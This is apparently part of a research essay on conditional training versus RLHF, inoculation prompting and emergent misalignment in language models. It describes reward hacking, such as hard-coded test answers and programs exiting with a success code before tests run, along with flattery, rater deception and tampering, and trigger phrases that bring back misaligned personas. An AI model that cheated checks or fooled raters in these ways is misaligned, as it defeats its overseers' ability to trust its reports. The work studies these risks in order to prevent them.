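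### Is conditioning better in kind?

The bounded step is one argument for preferring conditional training to RLHF in language models. Another is that a conditional model continues its pretraining task of predicting text, with the rating as one more input. RLHF instead trains the model to produce whatever text earns a high score, and when the KL penalty is weak, this removes any variety that affects the score. A conditional model should keep the variety of its data, which is useful to a writer who wants several continuations to choose from. The user can also request a score that is high but regularly achieved. This is a form of quantilisation, sampling from the better part of an ordinary distribution instead of seeking the maximum, and it leaves less room for responses that fool the rater.

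Conditional training may perform worse than reward-model methods because predicting a whole distribution of responses is harder than finding one good response. The model also exploits raters more when asked for higher scores. For an agent that acts in the world, a variety of ordinary behaviour may be of little use.

The claim about variety has mixed support. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was trained to imitate highly rated samples, without a policy gradient, but its answers narrowed in much the same way as those of models trained with RLHF. This counts against the claim because filtering and conditional training have the same ideal target. However, OpenAI published few details, and several passes over the same data can narrow a model under any loss. Havrilla and colleagues' results also fail to support the claim. Their conditional model solved no more problems in 96 attempts than the PPO models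 did, whereas a model with more varied solutions should have solved more.

Another objection is that describing conditional training as prediction and reinforcement learning as steering exaggerates the difference between them. Both produce probabilities for the next token, and a developer can sample from either in the same ways. In practice, reinforcement learning rarely finds the highest-scoring policy, and researchers stop training when the samples look bad. The mathematics also supports the objection, because conditioning solves a KL-penalised reinforcement-learning problem. The two methods therefore differ in how strongly they optimise and in how training approaches the optimum.

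Supporters also see a safety benefit. They argue that a model that only predicts has no goals of its own, because a bias towards some goal would make its predictions worse and training would correct it. But a model asked for highly rated text predicts whatever text raters would favour, including text that misleads them. If the best-rated responses read as if a purposeful assistant wrote them, the conditional model will imitate that assistant too. The supporters' argument gives a reason to prefer modest requests and few rounds, but it doesn't establish that a conditional model is a safer kind of system.

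### Coverage and fresh samples

Reinforcement learning's main practical advantage is that it samples from the current model throughout training. Whether this helps depends on how often the reference model already produces good responses. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure this by a model's coverage,

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x\mid x)}\right],$$

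where $\mathcal{Y}^*_x$ is the set of best responses to prompt $x$. This is the average number of samples needed to see one of them, so a lower value is better. Best-of-$N$ misses every best response with a probability of at most $\mathcal{C}_{\mathrm{ref}}/N$.

If coverage is good, a fixed batch contains plenty of good examples, and conditional training can learn from it. If a good response has a probability of 1%, eight samples contain one for only 8% of prompts. If learning from those prompts raised the probability on other prompts to 10%, eight new samples would contain a good response 57% of the time. Fresh samples are therefore most useful when good responses are rare at first but become more common as the model learns from related problems. Zhao and colleagues add that sampling from the current model exposes its mistakes, which an old dataset may not contain.

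However, policy gradients can make the best answer less likely even when the reference model already gives it fairly often. Suppose the model gives the best answer, worth 1, 20% of the time, an answer worth 0.9 50% of the time, and many different worthless answers the rest of the time. Reinforcement learning strengthens common answers faster than rare ones. If each answer has its own adjustable score, one exact policy-gradient step with a learning rate of 1 raises the 0.9 answer from 50% to 52% and lowers the best answer from 20% to 19.8%, even though the average reward rises. If the rewards are chances of approval, conditioning on approval multiplies each answer's probability by its reward and renormalises, which raises the best answer to 31%. Exact conditioning never makes the answer with the highest approval chance less likely.

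Huang and colleagues prove that this effect can become severe. They construct a case in which the reference model gives the best response at least one time in six, yet policy gradients drive its probability close to zero and then need exponentially many steps to recover. A KL penalty towards the original model doesn't prevent this, since a penalty weak enough to permit real improvement is also too weak to preserve the best response's probability. They solve the problem by repeatedly resetting the reference to the latest model and keeping the penalty strong. In the ideal case, each round of repeated conditional training also solves a KL-penalised problem with the latest model as the reference. Versions of PPO and GRPO with resets share this structure, so the theorem supports taking small, repeated steps but doesn't favour either family of methods.

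Neither family of methods can reliably find outputs that the reference model never produces. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study a simplified language model in which only the final layer is trained. On prompts where the reference model gives the right answer with probability $\alpha$, the number of rewards needed grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$, which is close to the best possible. On prompts where it does no better than chance, the number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. Rewarding each correct token, rather than the finished answer, avoids this exponential growth.

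The algorithm behind the efficient result is essentially filtering, since it can draw responses from the reference model and applies the ordinary next-token gradient to the correct ones. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's analysis gives a slower rate for the version that samples only from the current policy. Fresh sampling should therefore do better when the model's progress makes new good responses reachable, when rewards are reliable enough to optimise strongly, or when the developer wants the best response rather than a typical approved one.

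### What developers use

Developers of leading language models have mostly chosen policy optimisation. Huang and colleagues call it the reinforcement-learning method of choice in practice and cite the work behind DeepSeek's and Kimi's reasoning models. They attribute this to rewards letting a capable model improve beyond the demonstrations available to it. They also find little agreement on the details. Even the recipes for leading open models optimise different objectives, and the Kimi models use a squared-error loss instead of the usual policy gradient.

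Few developers use only one training method. Zhao and colleagues describe a shift from simple instruction tuning to multi-stage pipelines. Training on existing responses introduces behaviour that the model would rarely produce by itself, reinforcement learning corrects the model on its own samples, and distillation transfers the result to later models. DeepSeek's training of R1 on a filtered dataset is one such stage. Conditional training could serve as another without replacing the rest.

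The spread of automatic checkers has weakened one argument for conditional training, which is that optimising a reward invites gaming. Karpathy's complaint about gaming concerned learned reward models. A proof checker or a test suite is much harder to fool, so a developer can optimise against it for longer. The argument still applies to essays, advice and conversation, where assessing quality depends on a learned judge.

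Reinforcement learning may not be necessary even in mathematics, where it is heavily used. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning mainly changes the ranking of a few tokens to which the base model already gives high probability. The paper's alternative trains on the base model's own solutions, contrasting good ones with bad ones only at points where the model is uncertain. It matches or beats reinforcement learning with far less computing. This is evidence that models can learn from existing samples with little computing, but the method compares responses directly instead of putting a rating in the prompt.

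## What the model keeps from examples labelled bad

Conditional training makes a badly rated response more likely after the label "bad", whereas reinforcement learning makes it less likely. Anyone who can put that label in the prompt can therefore ask for such responses. Luo and colleagues' model learned to tell good work from bad, solving 68.5% of problems when given a positive critique and 17.1% when given a negative one.

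The strength of this bad mode depends on the developer's threshold. As derived earlier, a label that covers a share $m$ of the text can make a sentence at most $1/m$ times as likely. Korbak and colleagues tended to set cautious thresholds, labelling only about the safest 5% of sentences "good". Their "bad" label then covered about 95% of the text, so in a typical context it could make a sentence at most 1.05 times as likely. Their models tended to write toxic text under "bad", though not all the time. If a developer used "bad" for only the worst 1% of text, the label could make a sentence up to 100 times as likely.

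### Reading and blocking the label

*How to Control an LLM’s Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, a forum post responding to Korbak's paper, gives the longest argument for such labels. (P(DOOM) is the author's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) The post argues that a model trained only on good text has to extrapolate when it encounters anything bad, which fits Maini and colleagues' results with the safest text.

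Labels also help developers monitor a model. If the training text marks deceitful passages with a "deceit" tag, the developer can record the tag's probability as the model writes, before setting it to zero. A sudden rise would indicate that a prompt is pushing the model towards deceit, even if the output still looks harmless. SafeBeam uses the same kind of prediction, and together with harmfulness tags it made Maini and colleagues' models safer. Applying this method to deceit would be harder, because the developer first needs a classifier that recognises it.

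The post responds that this classifier only has to catch past internet writers, who had no reason to evade it. In reinforcement learning, the policy trains against the classifier and may learn to evade it. This is an advantage, but the post concedes that the method covers only the kinds of bad behaviour someone has thought to label, and that it would be hard to make robust to skilled attacks.

### Who can reach the bad mode

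Commenters on the post objected that a software bug or leaked weights could turn the bad mode on. One added that blocking the label would stop the model from warning users of danger. The author replied that developers should tag text that deceives but not text about deception, so that the model can still report someone else's lie. Maini and colleagues' recipe partly supports this distinction, because texts explaining why content is harmful made their models safer.

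Misuse is harder to prevent. Before release, a developer can delete the bad label's row of weights, as Lu and colleagues suggest for their worst quantiles. But the rest of the network stays the same, so someone with the weights could search for a replacement. The post also calls it unwise to release a model with a working "criminality" tag, and suggests training a copy to imitate the model with the tag permanently off. Blocking the label also fails when the prompt makes bad text likely, as Korbak's red-teaming showed.

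Developers can't avoid a bad mode by leaving the labels out. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on an unlabelled mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3% when the instructions asked for answers in a code template. The model had learned to associate misaligned answers with the format of the insecure code, and a developer who didn't know about that code would have had no reason to test for this.

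### Asking for the behaviour in order to prevent it

Since 2025, researchers have trained models with instructions that ask for bad behaviour so that the models don't behave badly in ordinary use. In inoculation prompting, the training data teach both a useful behaviour and an unwanted one. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, trains with the ordinary next-token loss, and leaves the instruction out when using the model.

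Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When "You always speak in Spanish" preceded every training example, the trained model answered other questions in English, often still in capitals. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, one of which was insecure code. Inoculation largely kept the behaviour from spreading to other tasks, but the models still wrote insecure code when the instruction was absent after training.

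Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, targeted the behaviour itself. They trained Qwen-2-7B on programs that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. They added instructions to the training prompts, such as a request for code that works only on the provided test. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the trained model wrote more correct programs than before training, although every training example contained a hard-coded answer. The method also reduced flattery in a mathematics task, reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, and toxicity in replies to Reddit posts.

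Tan and colleagues attribute the effect to the instruction making the training text less surprising. Suppose the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. The gradient of the loss with respect to that word's raw score is the probability minus 1, so its size falls from 0.99 to 0.05. Training then pushes the model much less towards Spanish in general. In line with this, instructions that didn't describe the unwanted behaviour were ineffective, even when they were worded much like one that worked.

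Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that drew out more of the behaviour before training usually prevented more of it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth case, with Qwen-2-7B, no instruction drew out any cheating before training, but the instructions still worked, so surprise can't be the whole explanation. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work that attributes part of the effect to training under any fixed prompt, whatever its meaning.

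### How this differs from a bad label

Both methods tie unwanted behaviour to a condition that the developer later leaves out. In conditional training, the label gets its meaning from the contrast between good and bad examples, so the developer has to know which examples are bad. An inoculation prompt can be the same on every example. It then doesn't distinguish one training response from another, so its meaning has to come from what the model has already learned. Wichers and colleagues point out that the developer needs only a description of the unwanted behaviour. However, training may then contain no examples without the instruction. In that case, the loss doesn't constrain the model's behaviour when the instruction is absent, which depends on how the model generalises.

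Recontextualisation, which Azarbal and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes the instruction between sampling and training. As Dubiński and colleagues describe it, the developer samples a response $y$ under an instruction $c_-$ that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on it under an instruction $c_+$ that permits misbehaviour:

$$y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,c_-),\qquad L(\theta)=-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c_+).$$

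| Method | Training responses | Condition in training | Condition in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Good and bad | The feedback each response received | Good feedback |
| Inoculation prompting | Useful but partly unwanted | A request for the unwanted part | No such request |
| Recontextualisation | Sampled while discouraging misbehaviour | Permission to misbehave | An ordinary prompt |

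Conditional training widens the gap between the model's behaviour under the good and bad labels, because it trains the model on each response under the label that response received. Recontextualisation narrows the gap by teaching the model to behave the same way when instructions permit misbehaviour as it does when they discourage it. It therefore doesn't deliberately teach the model to behave badly under one of the conditions, but it does depend on the model behaving better when instructions discourage misbehaviour.

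### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

Anthropic has applied inoculation to reinforcement learning, where models may discover cheats that earn a high reward. Dubiński and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the method reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90%. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* reports that Anthropic has also used the method on two of its released models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but cites later work in which it gave only partial protection against reward hacking.

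In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated nearly 100% of the time with the training instruction present and almost never without it. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026), one known drawback of the method is that the instruction can steer exploration during training towards the unwanted strategies, so the model may practise cheating more than it otherwise would.

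### When the behaviour comes back

The obvious trigger for the behaviour is the instruction used in training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that gives a model Hitler's persona when a question asks for a certain answer format. Without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler in 31% of replies to such questions. After inoculation with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven of the ten resulting models did so at most 1% of the time. Restoring that instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%, far above the 31% without inoculation.

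Less obvious triggers also brought the persona back in some models, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the training instruction. The result varied widely between training runs. With a differently worded inoculation, only prompts very close to the original had any effect.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young, Korbak and others (2026) tested whether a new token would make a tighter boundary. They added a quarantine token to a 120-billion-parameter model. They first trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents that described AI systems misbehaving in "quarantine" and behaving well elsewhere, then fine-tuned it on risky medical, financial and sporting advice with the new token in the instructions. Developers can block such a token, as the forum post proposes.

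Without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that hadn't seen the documents. But ordinary English words brought the risky advice back.

| Instruction at test time | Risky advice | Other misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an AI assistant." | 21% | 17% |
| The same, "in sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| The same, "in simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
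| The same, "in quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

None of these instructions contained the token, and none had any effect before the fine-tuning on risky advice. The word "quarantine" removed all the protection against risky advice. This is the most direct evidence against relying on a blocked label, because it shows that the model's association with similar contexts remains even when the developer keeps the token out of the text. O'Brien and colleagues also found that the method did no better overall than ordinary inoculation prompting, and that using six times as many documents made it worse. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training on synthetic documents failed to inoculate a model against misalignment from reward hacking.

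Some choices of training data reduce the leakage. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated models on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own wrong answers, it gave misaligned responses to other questions 11.6% of the time under the training instruction, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the answers. Related and opposite instructions no longer had any effect. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning behind each wrong answer reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. These results suggest that conditional training on a model's own samples may leak less than training on collected text, though the benefit didn't extend to every model.

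Developers could also use the model's internal activations to search for triggers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that prompts that bring back more of the suppressed behaviour produce activations closer to those of the training instruction. Similarity of activations predicted a trigger's strength better than similarity of wording did.

Riché and colleagues put the bad mode in separate weights by training a small add-on to the network on the unwanted behaviour alone. They freeze this add-on, keep it attached while a second one learns the task, and then delete the first. This answers the objection about leaked weights better than deleting a label does, because the deleted weights held much of the behaviour. In their tests, the method produced fewer surprising triggers than inoculation prompting, and it worked for behaviour that no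 instruction could draw out, such as hate speech from a model trained to refuse. But the version with the fewest triggers also kept less of the useful behaviour, and the averages over nine tests are too uncertain to show how large the improvement is.

### "Rated good" and "good"

Even if the model never produced the behaviour it learned from examples labelled bad, the responses it gives when conditioned on "good" would still reflect the rater's mistakes. The label "good" means that the rater liked a response, and conditional training teaches the model to reproduce whatever the rater liked.

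Suppose 10% of sentences contain private information, and a detector finds 90% of them. The sentences it misses, 1% of the total, are labelled "good" along with the harmless 90%. A model that fits this data exactly, when asked for "good" text, reveals private information in $1/91$, or 1.1%, of sentences. More training doesn't lower this figure. If the detector always misses one way of writing an address, that form is 1.1 times as common in the model's "good" text as in ordinary text. A developer who tests the model with the same detector will find no errors.

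Flattery can grow in the same way. Say a user proposes a mistaken solution, and the reference model corrects it 80% of the time and agrees with it 20% of the time. If the rater approves half of the corrections and 90% of the agreements, one exact round of conditioning raises agreement to 31%, and five rounds raise it to 83%.

Correct ratings don't always prevent this. In Wichers and colleagues' mathematics data, the user's proposed answer was always right, and every training response praised the user and confirmed the answer. A careful rater could have called all of these responses good. The trained model still agreed with users who were wrong, because agreeing with the user was always correct in its training data.

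*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) adds a label for the evaluation that produced the feedback. The developer can then distinguish approval by a weak evaluation from approval by a strong one, and request behaviour suited to the strong one. The paper's two experiments are deliberately small. If the strongest evaluation has few examples, the method relies on the model to extend a pattern beyond its data.

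### Requests that a fooled rater explains best

When asked for a very high score, a model that is good at prediction writes the kind of response that would most plausibly have received it. That may be an excellent response, but it may also be one that deceived the rater or tampered with the scoring. By Bayes' rule, deception or tampering becomes a more likely explanation as the requested score rises.

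Suppose the scores of honest responses follow a bell curve, while one response in 100,000 corrupts the rater and always gets the top score. The table shows what an exactly trained model would do.

| Requested score, in standard deviations above average | Honest responses that reach it | Share of the model's responses that corrupt the rater |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 | 2.3% | 0.04% |
| At least 3 | 0.13% | 0.7% |
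| At least 4 | 0.003% | 24% |
| At least 5 | 0.00003% | 97% |

Corruption is equally rare in the reference model in every row. It takes over because honest responses run out first.

The argument assumes that the model has learned, from its data or pretraining, that raters can be corrupted. It also assumes that the model interprets rare scores according to Bayes' rule, although training doesn't determine how it will respond to requests outside the training data. When Hu and colleagues requested a score of 5.0, their model gave good answers, so an extreme request doesn't always lead to corruption. But their model was small by current standards, and its training scores came from a fixed reward model that its responses couldn't alter.

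*Shallow Beliefs* describes a more realistic case from programming, a cheat in which a program exits with a success code before the tests can run. If a model solves a hard problem in one attempt out of 1,000 and writes this cheat in one out of 100, then 91% of the programs labelled "passed" are cheats. Asking for "passed" is an ordinary request, but on this problem a program with that label most likely got it by cheating. Asking for a lower score can't help when the only other label is "failed", so the developer has to fix the test or label the cheats separately.
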